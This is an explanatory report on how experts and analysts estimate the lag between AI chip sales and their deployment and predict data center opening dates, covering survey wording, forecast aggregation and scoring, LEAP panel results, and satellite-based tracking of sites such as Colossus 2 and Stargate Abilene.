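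Europe 2031 checks the 370 gigawatts against Patel's estimate of how many chips the world's most advanced lithography machines, which print the finest circuits, could produce. If half their capacity went to AI, they could make 390 to 430 gigawatts' worth of chips between 2026 and 2031. The comparison counts every chip made by the end of the period as part of the compute supply, allowing no time for installation. The error would be small, because Europe 2031 expects growth to have slowed to 1.25-fold a year by then. At that rate, a three-month lag removes only about 5 percent, or 20 gigawatts.

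Most of this shared evidence is about the number of chips rather than the lag. Epoch AI's two publications agree on a lag of roughly one quarter because the second builds on the first and both cite CoreWeave. Dean and Europe 2031 don't give a figure for the lag. "About one quarter" is therefore at most a shared assumption, and calling it a consensus would imply that several experts had reached it separately.

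Futurum's survey is the only sizable body of evidence from outside this circle. If its answers describe the deployment lag, averaging the operational share over the survey's brackets, at threefold annual growth, gives about 65 percent. That is 13 million working H100e out of 20 million, compared with about 15 million when the same formula uses a single lag of one quarter. A uniform lag of 4.7 months, which is still within Epoch AI's range, would also give 65 percent. The survey is therefore a reason to take the longer half of that range seriously, but its respondents and end point differ too much from Epoch AI's to justify moving the median all the way to 4.7 months.

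## How can expert estimates of the lag be combined?

Only Epoch AI has published an estimate of the deployment lag itself, so getting others would mean asking people who build servers, install racks or run data centers how long chips take to come into use after production. The combined estimate would depend on what these people know, how the question is worded and how their answers are combined.

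### Writing a question with only one meaning

Experts who agree about every fact can still give different estimates of the lag if they start counting from different events. For the hypothetical chip described earlier, one expert could answer 6 weeks, counting from the server's arrival, another 12 weeks, counting from the sale, and a third 15 weeks, counting from packaging. The average is 11 weeks, which is wrong for all three intervals.

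A better question might read:

> Consider the Nvidia GB300 chips that are bound for data centers in the United States and whose revenue Nvidia books between October 1 and December 31, 2026. For each chip, count the weeks from the day Nvidia books the revenue to the day the chip has passed its acceptance tests and its owner can run work on it, even if no work is waiting. What will the median lag be? Give your 5th, 25th, 50th, 75th and 95th percentiles.

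The percentiles express the expert's uncertainty about the median lag. An expert who gives 8 weeks as the 5th percentile sees a 5 percent chance that the true median is shorter. If the question did not mention the median, some experts would give a range for individual chips and others for the typical chip. The words "bound for" also matter, because a question about chips already installed in the United States would leave out those still in storage and make the lag look too short.

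Whether the slowest tenth of chips wait four months or a year affects the amount of working compute but not the median lag. It would therefore help to also ask experts what share of the chips will be usable three, six and twelve months after sale.

The wording of a survey question can change experts' forecasts substantially. In a 2023 survey, AI researchers estimated when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, and when machines would be able to do so for every occupation. The two questions mean nearly the same thing, but the combined forecasts reached a 50 percent chance in 2047 for tasks and in 2110 for occupations (Adamczewski, 2024, *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*). Researchers also gave later dates when asked for the probability of a milestone by a given year than when asked for the year by which it would have a given probability.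 An organizer could check for this effect by asking half the experts how many weeks the median chip will take to start running and the other half how likely it is to be running within 13 weeks.

Detailed rules don't always keep people from misreading a survey question. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes LEAP, a monthly survey of AI experts that gives respondents detailed rules for how each question will be settled. LEAP still had to drop a question about AI in schools because so many people misread it. Another question asked what percentage of the panel would say in 2030 that AI progress had been slow, moderate or rapid. An expert who is certain that a quarter of the panel will choose "rapid" should answer 25 percent, whatever they think the chance of rapid progress is. According to comments under the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing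 LEAP*, the institute, which runs the panel, confused these two percentages in its report and later corrected it. A survey about the lag should ask how long chips wait, rather than what other experts will say about it.

It is easier to write a precise question about public data. Good Judgment Open's *As of 18 December 2026, how powerful will the largest announced frontier…* concerns the largest data center planned in the United States. It specifies the data source, the column and the hour at which to read it, so there could be little doubt about the answer. But the question covers announced plans, which don't show how long chips wait to be deployed, and no comparable public column exists for the deployment lag.

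### Mean, median or geometric mean?

In this invented example, five experts estimate the typical lag at 0.5, 0.75, 1, 1.5 and 3 quarters. The median is the middle answer. The geometric mean is the fifth root of the five numbers multiplied together, and the ordinary mean is their sum divided by five. The table shows the operational share that each result implies, assuming threefold annual growth in chips sold, and what that share amounts to for the 20 million H100e sold by the end of 2025.

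| Method | Combined lag (quarters) | Operational share | Working H100e | Combined lag if the highest answer were 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 1.00 | 76% | 15.2 million | 1.00 |
| Geometric mean | 1.11 | 74% | 14.7 million | 1.28 |
| Mean | 1.35 | 69% | 13.8 million | 1.95 |

Every row uses the same expert answers, but the choice of method changes the estimate of working compute by up to 1.4 million H100e, more than twice the compute Epoch AI attributes to SpaceXAI.

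A single high answer can raise the mean a lot. In Adamczewski's survey data, researchers estimated the number of years until there would be a 50 percent chance that machines could do every occupation. The median answer was 70 years, but a few enormous answers pulled the mean up to about 784,000 years.

The geometric mean treats lags of half a quarter and two quarters as equally far from one quarter, because the first is half as long and the second is twice as long. This makes sense if experts tend to be wrong by a percentage rather than by a fixed number of weeks. Very high estimates still affect it, but much less than they affect the arithmetic mean.

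The median is unaffected by how far the extreme answers are from the rest. This protects it from careless answers and typing errors, but if the expert who said three quarters is the only one who has seen the warehouses, most of what that expert knows is lost. Murphy and colleagues note that researchers have developed many elaborate methods for combining estimates, but that a simple median performs quite well in a wide range of settings.

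The result can also depend on whether an analyst converts the experts' lags into operational shares before or after combining them. Converting first leaves the median at 76 percent, but raises the mean from 69 to 71 percent and lowers the geometric mean from 74 to 69 percent. The median is therefore the safest choice if some readers care about the lag and others about working compute.

### Combining ranges as well as single figures

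Experts who give percentiles provide more information, but there are two ways to combine their percentiles. Suppose one expert is sure that the lag is between 0.5 and 1 quarter, another is sure that it is between 2 and 2.5 quarters, and each considers every value in their own range equally likely.

Suppose one expert is certain the lag is between 0.5 and 1 quarter, and another is certain it is between 2 and 2.5. Averaging percentiles means averaging the two experts' 5th percentiles, then their 50th, and so on. This gives a range of 1.25 to 1.75 quarters, which both experts had ruled out. Averaging probabilities means averaging the chances the experts give each possible lag. This gives a 50 percent chance of a lag between 0.5 and 1 quarter, a 50 percent chance of one between 2 and 2.5, and no chance of anything in between.

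Both results have an average of 1.5 quarters, but only the second preserves the disagreement. Averaging probabilities is clearly better if only one expert can be right. If each is partly right, perhaps because one knows Google's data centers and the other knows smaller companies, a lag in the middle may be more realistic. Using the median leaves less to decide, because Adamczewski finds that it gives the same answer whether it is applied to the probabilities or to the lags.

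Murphy and colleagues cite research showing that averaging accurate probabilities from several experts gives an inaccurate result, usually a range that is too wide. They still use averaging to show the full spread of opinion, but warn that it may not give the most accurate forecast.

Experts may also disagree by a large factor about an unlikely event, such as a typical lag of over a year. If one says 1 percent and the other says 10 percent, the ordinary average is 5.5 percent. If the first expert had instead said 0.1 percent, a tenth of the original estimate, the average would barely change, to 5.05 percent. Some researchers prefer the geometric mean of the odds, which in Adamczewski's calculation falls from about 3.2 percent to 1 percent with the same change. The larger drop is justified only if the expert has a real reason for saying 0.1 percent and isn't merely overconfident.

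Most surveys ask for only a few percentiles, so the analyst has to fit a curve to them, and a poor choice of curve can misrepresent the expert's opinion. Suppose an expert gives 0.5, 1 and 3 quarters as the 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles. This expert expects most chips to start quickly but sees some chance of severe delays. A lognormal curve, which Epoch AI uses, can match any two of these numbers but not all three. If it matches the first two, it puts the 95th percentile at 2 quarters instead of 3, which removes much of the risk of severe delays.

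### Feedback, track records and markets

In the Delphi method, which researchers at the RAND Corporation developed in the 1950s, experts learn from each other without meeting. Each expert sends an estimate and the reasons for it to an organizer, who circulates an anonymous summary. The experts then revise their estimates, and the process repeats until the estimates stop changing much. Anonymity makes it easier to disagree with a famous colleague and less embarrassing to change one's mind.

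Delphi could be especially useful for the lag because it can expose misunderstandings. The expert who said three quarters might explain that they counted from when a customer orders the chips. After another expert points out that the lag should be counted from the sale, the first might lower their estimate to 1.25 quarters. If the first expert instead explains that a late substation kept thousands of chips in storage, the other four might raise their estimates.

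In their 1999 review, *The Delphi technique as a forecasting tool*, Rowe and Wright found that Delphi groups did better than a simple combination of separate answers in 12 of 16 comparisons and worse in two. But experts can move toward the majority view merely because it is the majority view. The organizer should therefore keep the first-round answers, which are the only ones the experts gave independently.

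Another approach is to give more weight to experts who have been right before. In a method developed by the risk researcher Roger Cooke, experts also answer test questions to which the organizer knows or will soon know the answers, giving a 5th, 50th and 95th percentile for each. Over 20 test questions, the true answer should fall between an expert's 5th and 95th percentiles about 18 times. An expert whose ranges contain it only nine times is overconfident and gets little or no weight. Among experts whose ranges are reliable, those with narrower ranges get more weight. The organizer then uses these weights to average all the experts' probabilities.

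If the expert who said three quarters earned half the total weight on the test and the other four split the rest equally, the mean would rise from 1.35 to 1.97 quarters and the operational share would fall from 69 to 58 percent. The choice of test questions can therefore change the combined estimate substantially.

Performance weighting has a good record when the test questions suit the subject. In *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* (2017), Colson and Cooke compared it with equal weighting on test questions not used to set the weights. Performance weighting did better in 26 of 33 studies. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives a more recent example with AI forecasters. A team of the ten best forecasting bots finished only 0.26 points per question behind ten professional human forecasters, while a team of all 274 bots finished 12.08 points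 behind.

Good test questions about the lag are hard to find, because organizers rarely know how long past installations took. They could ask instead about Nvidia's next quarterly revenue or the opening date of a particular building, but someone who can predict Nvidia's revenue may know nothing about testing a liquid-cooled rack.

In a prediction market, traders buy and sell a contract that pays, say, $1 if an event happens, so a price of 30 cents implies a chance of roughly 30 percent. Traders with better information can profit by trading on it, which should move the price toward the truth. But Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, complains that markets cover only a small selection of general-interest questions and that people exploit the wording of the rules for settling them.

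A market also needs a public answer to decide who gets paid, and the deployment lag doesn't have one. If the operator used Epoch AI's estimate of the world's working compute, traders would be betting on the lag that Epoch AI assumes, so someone who knew the true lag could lose money.

### What happened to analysts' spending forecasts

The best-documented combined forecasts in this industry are financial analysts' estimates of how much each company will spend. Data firms average the estimates from many banks and brokers and publish the result as the consensus. At the start of both 2024 and 2025, the consensus implied that hyperscalers would increase their capital expenditure by about 20 percent that year, but the increase was more than 50 percent both times, according to Goldman Sachs' *Why AI Companies May Invest More than $500 Billion in 2026* (2025).

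The forecasts for 2026 were also far too low. In mid-2025, analysts expected four of the largest hyperscalers to spend $402 billion in 2026, according to Morningstar's *A $400 billion bonanza*. By December 2025, the consensus for hyperscalers had risen to $527 billion. In January 2026, the plans of Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft alone totaled more than $640 billion, including an estimate for Microsoft (Fitzgerald, *Follow the CAPEX*, 2026). By August, the consensus had reached $794 billion, about 50% more than in December, according to Goldman Sachs' *Global AI Investment Is Forecast to Exceed $1 Trillion in 2026* (2026).

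These totals do not all measure the same thing. EconoTimes' *Big Tech Earnings Put AI Returns in Focus Ahead of Fed Decision* (2026) notes that the data firm FactSet's estimate of about $800 billion includes finance leases and customers' prepayments. But differences in definition cannot explain most of the error. Fitzgerald puts the four companies' latest plans for 2026 at $720 billion to $740 billion, about 80 percent more than analysts expected in mid-2025.

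Analysts have repeatedly expected growth in the four companies' capital spending to slow soon. In December 2025 they expected annual growth to fall to 25 percent by the end of 2026, but in the third quarter of 2026 the companies spent 84 percent more than a year earlier. The forecasts in Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)* also show a slowdown, with growth of about 40 percent in 2027 and almost none from then until 2030. Goldman Sachs thinks the 2027 consensus is probably too low again.

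Knowing about the bias helped somewhat. In December 2025, Goldman Sachs used past technology booms to argue that 2026 spending could exceed the consensus by as much as $200 billion. The top of that range, $727 billion, was much closer to the later figures than the consensus was.

Many well-paid specialists with a strong interest in being right made the same mistake about spending for three years. Averaging their forecasts removed the errors that differed between analysts but left the one they shared. Because these errors were about spending, they don't show whether experts would put the lag too high or too low.

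### How many independent experts is a group worth?

A standard formula shows how much a shared error reduces the value of a group. Suppose each of *n* experts makes an error with variance *σ²*, and any two experts' errors have a correlation of *ρ*. The variance of the error in their average is:

*σ² × (1 + (n − 1)ρ) ÷ n*

For *m* fully independent experts, it would be *σ² ÷ m*. Setting the two equal shows how many independent experts the group is worth:

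*m = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)ρ)*

Ten experts whose errors correlate at 0.6 give about as much information as 1.6 independent experts (10 ÷ 6.4). The table gives the result for other groups.

| Experts asked | Correlation 0 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.0 | 1.7 | 1.3 | 1.1 |
| 5 | 5.0 | 2.8 | 1.5 | 1.1 |
| 10 | 10.0 | 3.6 | 1.6 | 1.1 |
| 100 | 100.0 | 4.8 | 1.7 | 1.1 |

A group of experts whose errors correlate at *ρ* can never be worth more than *1 ÷ ρ* independent experts, however large the group. Two experts whose errors correlate at 0.2 are worth about as much as a hundred whose errors correlate at 0.6. Finding somebody with different information, such as a technician who commissions clusters, is therefore better than surveying another fifty people who have read the same reports.

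If each expert is typically wrong by half a quarter, or about six and a half weeks, the average of ten independent experts would typically be wrong by about two weeks. If the experts' errors had a correlation of 0.6, the average would typically be wrong by about five weeks. Their answers would also be closer together, because a shared error moves them all in the same direction. The standard deviation of the answers would be about four weeks, compared with six and a half if the experts were independent. An organizer who used this agreement to judge the reliability of the average would therefore become more confident as the correlation rose, even though the average would be less reliable.

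Nobody has measured the correlation for estimates of the lag. It is probably high, since so much of the published evidence comes from CoreWeave.

AI forecasters could make this problem worse. Alexander reports that they now match or beat the best human forecasters on ordinary questions, and a researcher can cheaply collect a hundred of their forecasts in an afternoon. But these systems draw on the same public sources. FutureSearch, a startup that sells AI-generated forecasts, used Epoch AI's figures for power overheads to estimate the computing capacity of the AI laboratory Reflection AI. If those figures are wrong, its estimate will be wrong in the same direction as Epoch AI's, and repeating the forecast will not correct the error.

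Survey organizers can introduce a shared error themselves. When LEAP asked how many American work hours would involve help from generative AI, it told respondents that the current figure was 2 percent. A later revision of the paper that supplied this figure gave a range with a midpoint of about 4 percent. A survey about the lag that began by quoting CoreWeave's three months would probably pull answers toward that number. Organizers could ask for a first estimate before showing any background material.

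Groups with different skills can also err in the same direction. In an earlier forecasting tournament, specialists and "superforecasters", people with outstanding records in such contests, predicted how well AI would do on three tests, and AI did better than either group expected. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, the specialists gave the actual results probabilities of 21, 25 and 44 percent, and the superforecasters gave them 9, 7 and 20 percent. Combining the two groups' predictions would have produced a less accurate forecast than using the specialists' alone.

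### The LEAP panel as a working example

LEAP began in June 2025 and is due to run for at least three years. By the first report, 339 experts had taken part: 76 computer scientists, 76 people from AI companies, 68 economists and 119 policy specialists. The panel also includes 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public. Each survey has five or six questions, and experts spend a median of 44 minutes on it. Experts receive $2,000 for a full year, and the most accurate forecasters can win extra prizes.

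Murphy and colleagues tried to make the panel representative of the experts they had invited. For example, they gave less weight to respondents with ties to effective altruism, a movement that includes many people worried about AI risk, because this group made up 28 percent of respondents but 14 percent of those invited. This made no important difference to the results.

For most quantities, each participant gives a 25th, 50th and 75th percentile. The figure that LEAP attributes to the "median expert" is the median of all the experts' 50th percentiles. The reports add several measures of uncertainty, which are easy to confuse. For the share of American work hours that will involve generative AI in 2030, they are:

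| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Median of the experts' central forecasts | 18% |
| Middle half of the experts' central forecasts | 9% to 30% |
| Median 25th and median 75th percentile forecasts | 9% to 28% |
| Middle half after averaging everyone's probabilities | 7.3% to 34.6% |

The second row shows how much the experts disagree, the third shows how unsure a typical expert is, and the last row combines the two. Across all such questions, disagreement and individual uncertainty each explain about half of the total variation. A report on the lag that gave only the second row would omit experts' doubts about their own answers. Short summaries can omit even more. In *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, the forecasting company Good Judgment objected that the institute's blog post about a later survey had left out nuance in the full report.

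The LEAP surveys described here covered data centers but not the deployment lag. In late 2025, LEAP asked for the total capacity of operating data centers of 100 megawatts or more. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that the median expert expected 92 gigawatts by the end of 2030, up from 36 in 2024, while superforecasters expected 86 and the public 83. The experts' forecast implies growth of about 17 percent a year. The AI Futures Project's forecast of 435 gigawatts for AI alone is nearly five times as high. In response to an earlier question, the median expert expected AI to use 7 percent of US electricity in 2030, up from about 1 percent.

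So far the panel has mostly underestimated how fast AI would improve. The median expert thought AI would score 75 percent on FrontierMath, a test of difficult mathematics problems, by the end of 2030. It had reached 94 percent by September 2026, according to *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026). In the late 2025 survey, the median expert predicted the best score on a hard programming test would be 14 percent in 2026 and 33 percent by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33 percent soon after the survey closed. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined annualized revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the two companies passed $100 billion in July.

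More recent forecasts have had the same problem. In spring 2026, LEAP asked experts how long a software task AI would complete 80 percent of the time by the end of the year, measured by the time a skilled person would need. The median answer was 3.4 hours. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that one model reached 3.1 hours before the survey closed. However, Todd, who is on the panel, notes that most forecasters correctly expected no large effects on employment or economic growth by now.

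This record is a reason for caution about the panel's forecasts of AI capabilities, but it is weak evidence of how well the panel's members would estimate the lag. LEAP chose its experts for their research, their work at AI companies or their influence on policy, and very few of them are likely to have experience with deliveries of server racks. A panel on the lag would need people from server makers, data center operators and the hyperscalers' purchasing departments, many of whom would need their employers' permission to answer.

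A survey about the lag could usefully question the same people repeatedly, as LEAP does. If the average estimate rose when Vera Rubin racks arrived, the organizers could then tell whether people had changed their minds or different people had answered.

### Scoring forecasts of the lag

A scoring rule is "proper" if forecasters can expect their best score by reporting what they believe. Murphy and colleagues cite evidence that people make more accurate forecasts when such a rule determines their reward.

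For a yes-or-no question, such as whether the typical lag will exceed 13 weeks, the Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 for yes and 0 for no. Lower scores are better. If the lag does exceed 13 weeks, a forecast of 70 percent scores *(0.7 − 1)²*, or 0.09, and a forecast of 20 percent scores 0.64.

For percentiles, a common choice is the pinball score. If the true lag is *x* and a forecaster gave *q* as the percentile *τ* (0.95 for the 95th), the penalty is:

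*τ × (x − q) if x is at least q, and (1 − τ) × (q − x) if x is below q*

A lag above the 95th percentile is therefore penalized 19 times as heavily as one the same distance below it. Suppose a cautious forecaster gives 0.5, 1 and 2 quarters as the 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles, while a confident one gives 0.9, 1 and 1.1. The table shows each forecaster's total penalty across the three percentiles for two possible outcomes.

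| True lag | Cautious forecaster | Confident forecaster |
|---|---|---|
| 1.05 quarters | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| 1.75 quarters | 0.45 | 1.04 |

Confidence pays if it is justified, but the confident forecaster loses much more in the second case than they gain in the first.

Finding the true lag is the hard part. Epoch AI's catalog of data centers might eventually provide it, but the share of the world's working compute that the catalog covers is still uncertain. Estimates of the world total scaled up from the catalog could therefore differ by a factor of 2.6. The totals for a one-quarter and a two-quarter lag differ by a factor of only 1.3, so the catalog cannot yet show which forecaster was closer.

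Questions about individual clusters would be easier to settle. A cloud company could record when each shipment arrived and when it passed its tests, then publish only the median time between the two, without naming customers or sites. Forecasters could learn their scores within a year, whereas some LEAP questions will not have answers until 2040. Nvidia or the server makers would still have to supply the date of sale.

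Even with good records, it would take a while to find out which experts were best. Quarterly chip sales give only four results a year, and a single fault like the GB200's overheating could affect several of them. Dozens of separate clusters would give more evidence, as long as they did not all use the same new rack.

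## How do analysts predict when a data center will start running?

Analysts predict when a data center will open by working out how far construction has progressed and how long the remaining stages usually take. The opening date affects the deployment lag because chips cannot run until their data center opens. It is easier to predict than the lag, and easier to check afterward, because a large data center is visible in satellite images and its builder has to file public documents.

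### From announcement to full capacity

Developers rarely wait for one stage to end before starting the next, so the order below is only approximate.

| Stage | Public evidence | What the evidence can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Announcement | Press releases | There may be no land, customer or money yet |
| Land | Purchase records, satellite images of clearing | The buyer may be a shell company |
| Permits | Local databases of air, water and building permits | Plans change, and some permits are not online |
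| Electricity | Utility and regulatory filings, images of substations or gas turbines | Equipment may be in place but not connected |
| Equipment orders | Occasional company statements | Most orders are private |
| Building shell | Images of foundations, steel and roof | The inside may be empty |
| Cooling | Images of chillers and cooling towers | Some designs keep the equipment indoors |
| First power | Company statements, heat in infrared video | Companies define "operational" differently |
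| Full capacity | Earnings calls, later images | Chips may still be missing |

Getting electricity is often the slowest stage. *How Long Does It Take to Power a Data Center?* (Lovely, 2026) reports that a building's shell takes 18 to 24 months to build in most American markets, while the average wait for power is four years, according to the property company JLL. The SemiAnalysis article *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled* (Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros, 2026) gives grid waits of 7 to 10 years in several metropolitan areas. Most of the critical electrical equipment takes more than a year to arrive, so large companies order transformers and switchgear well before construction starts. Some build gas plants next to their sites instead of waiting for the grid.

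Air quality permits are especially informative. Nearly every data center needs one for its diesel backup generators, and the application lists the number of generators and the capacity of each. Developers often buy enough generators to run the whole site, so their total capacity suggests the site's peak demand. Epoch AI warns that the largest AI data centers increasingly have much less backup power than their peak demand.

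It is harder to tell from outside whether a finished building is running. At Meta's Prometheus site in Ohio, infrared drone video from August 31, 2026 showed hot roof vents on four of six tent-like buildings. The power plant beside them was running at about 69 percent of capacity, close to the 67 percent expected if four of the six buildings were running. Epoch AI's *Meta Prometheus* therefore counts those four as operational and the other two as not.

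Company statements can settle whether a data center is running, but their wording can be ambiguous. In September 2026 Oracle said it had delivered six of the eight buildings at Abilene, with 618 megawatts of capacity, to its customer. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* takes "delivered" to mean that the chips were installed and ready, because Oracle owns the chips there and someone else runs the building. A landlord could use the same word for a building that has power but no chips.

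### Epoch AI's method

Epoch AI assumes that a building starts running 150 days after its roof is finished. The 150 days allow time for finishing the interior, installing the racks and connecting the network. If the cooling or power equipment is still missing by then, Epoch AI postpones the estimated start date until there is evidence of both.

The 150 days does not measure the deployment lag, because a company that times its purchases well can have its servers delivered near the end of that period. CoreWeave's figure of one to two months for fitting out a powered shell suggests that most of the 150 days goes into finishing the building.

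Amazon's site in New Carlisle, Indiana, suggests that the default of 150 days from roof to operation may be somewhat short. Building 11 had its roof by May 10, 2025, but Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle* counts it as operational from December 23, 227 days later. Building 16 took 178 days. The gap between satellite images may account for some of the extra time. For Buildings 17 and 18, Epoch AI allowed a month to finish the roofs and then the usual 150 days, which gave an operational date of June 21, 2026. When a June image showed generators and cooling units still under construction, Epoch AI moved the date back four months to October 19.

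A lack of power can cause a much longer delay. Two buildings at Meta's Hyperion site in Louisiana had roofs by April 2026, so the default prediction would have been that they would be running by that September. Epoch AI's *Meta Hyperion* instead forecasts that all nine buildings will be running by the end of 2028, when the local utility plans to finish two gas plants next to the site.

Epoch AI estimates a site's capacity from the cooling equipment outside, since nearly all the electricity that servers use turns into heat. Analysts count the chillers or cooling towers in satellite images, then estimate what each can remove from its size and its fans, using the specifications of hundreds of commercial products. Epoch AI then calculates:

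*IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead*

*total facility power = IT power × peak PUE*

The cooling overhead accounts for heat from lights and power supplies. Peak power usage effectiveness (PUE) is the ratio of the facility's total power capacity to its IT power capacity. Epoch AI assumes a peak PUE of 1.2 for hyperscalers and 1.4 for others unless it has better information.

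Product specifications suggest that a cooling unit's real capacity could be half or twice the estimate, depending on how its owner runs it, but in practice the errors have been smaller. In the two cases where Epoch AI found the true cooling capacity, its estimates were almost exact. At a Google building in Omaha, for example, the model gave 210.5 megawatts, and a permit implied about 212. In other cases, the estimates were between 77 and 118 percent of a reference value, such as one calculated from the number of chips. But Epoch AI had adjusted the model using those reference values, so it may be less accurate at new sites. For IT power, Epoch AI estimates that the true value is within a factor of 1.4 of its figure 80 percent of the time.

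Mistaking one type of cooling equipment for another can cause a much larger error. Epoch AI once mistook the air-cooled condensers at Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin for cooling towers and estimated 1.5 gigawatts, which was implausible for a building of that size. Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Wisconsin* now lists the first building at 369 megawatts of IT power. The method also fails at standard Amazon data centers, which have no obvious cooling fans outside.

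The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* explains that images at 50-centimeter resolution show most large features, but that recognizing the small fans on a chiller requires a resolution better than 30 centimeters. It also cites Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, who argued in 2024 that the number and type of chips are hard to determine from images. This is still true, because analysts can use cooling equipment to estimate how much heat a building can remove, but not to tell which chips are inside or whether they have arrived.

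When Epoch AI doesn't know which chips a site uses, it infers them from what the owner had bought one quarter earlier. Its catalog therefore already has an assumed deployment lag of one quarter built in, so measuring the lag by comparing the catalog's total computing power with chip sales would be partly circular. Comparisons based on disclosed chip counts would avoid this problem.

### A hypothetical site

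Suppose a hyperscaler announces a data center in June 2024 and promises to open it by the end of 2025. The early construction dates in this example roughly follow the pace at a Texas site described in Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Shackelford*, where steel went up about five and a half months after land clearing began and roofing was underway three months after that.

| Date | New evidence | Estimated start |
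|---|---|---|
| June 10, 2024 | Company announces the site | End of 2025 (company's date) |
| November 4, 2024 | Land clearing begins | No change |
| March 17, 2025 | Air permit lists 50 generators of 3 megawatts each | No change |
| April 21, 2025 | Steel frame visible | No change |
| September 1, 2025 | Roof complete | January 29, 2026 |
| February 3, 2026 | Half the chillers and all the transformers are missing | Postponed, no date |
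| May 12, 2026 | All 80 chillers in place, and the utility confirms the site has power | May 12, 2026 |

If each of the 80 chillers can remove 1.65 megawatts of heat, about as much as each chiller at Colossus 2, together they can remove 132 megawatts. Dividing by a cooling overhead of 1.1, assumed for this example, gives 120 megawatts of IT power. Multiplying that by a peak PUE of 1.2 gives 144 megawatts for the whole facility, close to the 150 megawatts of backup generators in the permit. Dividing and multiplying the IT power by Epoch AI's factor of 1.4 gives a range of 86 to 168 megawatts.

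The start date is uncertain too. Unless the utility says when it turned on the power, the building could have begun running at any time in the 14 weeks between the images of February 3 and May 12. That window is longer than the one-quarter lag that many analysts assume, so even a well-documented opening may not be dated precisely enough to show whether chips waited two months or four.

### How long the largest sites have taken

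Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) gave a range of 1 to 3.6 years from the start of construction to 1 gigawatt of total facility power, but part of that range came from forecasts. More recent dates are now available for six large sites, including those in Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* and *Microsoft Fairwater Atlanta*. The table counts months from the first land clearing, and "not yet" means not reached as of early December 2026.

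| Site | Land clearing began | First operation | Months to first operation | Months to 1 gigawatt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 | February 2025 | October 2025 | 8 | 16 |
| Stargate Abilene | May 2024 | September 2025 | 16 | 29 |
| New Carlisle | February 2024 | June 2025 | 16 | 25 |
| Fairwater Atlanta | April 2023 | October 2025 | 30 | Not yet, after 44 |
| Fairwater Wisconsin | July 2023 | April 2026 | 33 | Not yet, after 41 |
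| Prometheus | April 2022 | October 2025 | 42 | Not yet, after 56 |

The 1-gigawatt dates are calculated from Epoch AI's figures for IT power and the ratios above. If Epoch AI's capacity estimates are right, New Carlisle passed 1 gigawatt in March 2026 and Colossus 2 in June. The November date for Abilene is less certain because Epoch AI has no direct confirmation that the last two buildings are running. Colossus 2 has kept growing since June, and Epoch AI now puts its IT power alone at 1,246 megawatts.

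The three sites that have reached 1 gigawatt took 16 to 29 months. That range is a poor forecast for the next site because it leaves out slow projects that haven't finished. Three of these six projects are already well past 29 months and still haven't reached 1 gigawatt.

The starting points also differ. xAI already had a building at Colossus 2 when it began clearing the adjacent land, and it installed gas turbines across the state border in Mississippi, possibly to get approval sooner. Meta began clearing land for the first two Prometheus buildings seven months before the release of ChatGPT, so it may have changed its plans afterward.

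### Counting announcements or probable capacity

A forecaster who adds up every announced project will greatly overestimate how much capacity opens on time. *Data Center Construction Trends 2025-2027*, by SynMax, which sells construction data, reports that nearly 600 projects totaling more than 30 gigawatts were once supposed to open in 2026. SynMax now considers about 200 of them, totaling around 10 gigawatts, likely to open that year.

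Requests for grid connections inflate the total even more. By April 2026 the Texas grid operator was assessing requests from large users for more than 410 gigawatts, over 87 percent of it for data centers. The state's record demand is about 85 gigawatts. Knuhtsen and colleagues regard 311 gigawatts of the requests as phantom demand. A Texas law now requires applicants to show that they control their site and to pay at least $100,000 for a study, which has slowed speculative requests.

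SemiAnalysis tries to avoid this problem by reviewing each site separately, dozens of times a year. Its software searches thousands of local government and utility websites for filings. Its analysts compare these filings with satellite images, including some they order for a particular site and day. The analysts also visit sites, ask regulators for documents that are not online, and follow local opponents on social media.

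In SemiAnalysis's experience, a project has usually left the riskiest stage once it has at least two of secured land, a definite power source and approved permits, and preferably all three. Ordering equipment with a long delivery time is another good sign, because it requires a deposit. SemiAnalysis leaves low-probability projects out of its timelines and generally places other early ones in 2028 or later, whatever opening date the developer has announced.

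Knuhtsen and colleagues also check whether an announcement covers the first building or the whole campus. Cloudburst, a Texas developer, announced a 1.2-gigawatt campus but planned to open only 50 megawatts of it in 2026. Some public forecasts included all 1.2 gigawatts for that year.

Analysts could also keep every project but weight it by its chance of opening on time. The figures below are invented.

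| Project | Announced for this year | Chance of opening this year | Probable capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Press release only | 1,000 MW | 2% | 20 MW |
| Land and permits, but no power yet | 300 MW | 30% | 90 MW |
| Roofed, with power and cooling in place | 200 MW | 90% | 180 MW |
| Total | 1,500 MW | | 290 MW |

Counting every announced project gives a forecast of 1,500 megawatts, while counting only the nearly finished building gives 200. The probability-weighted total is much closer to 200, but it includes the chance that a few early projects will do better than expected. Its accuracy depends on the probabilities, which are hard to estimate for new developers with no track record.

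SemiAnalysis sells its model to technology companies and investors and doesn't fully disclose its methods, so outsiders can't check most of its dates. Its article on delays also advertises the model and repeatedly contrasts it with free forecasts. Epoch AI publishes its calculations for each site, which makes its mistakes easier to find.

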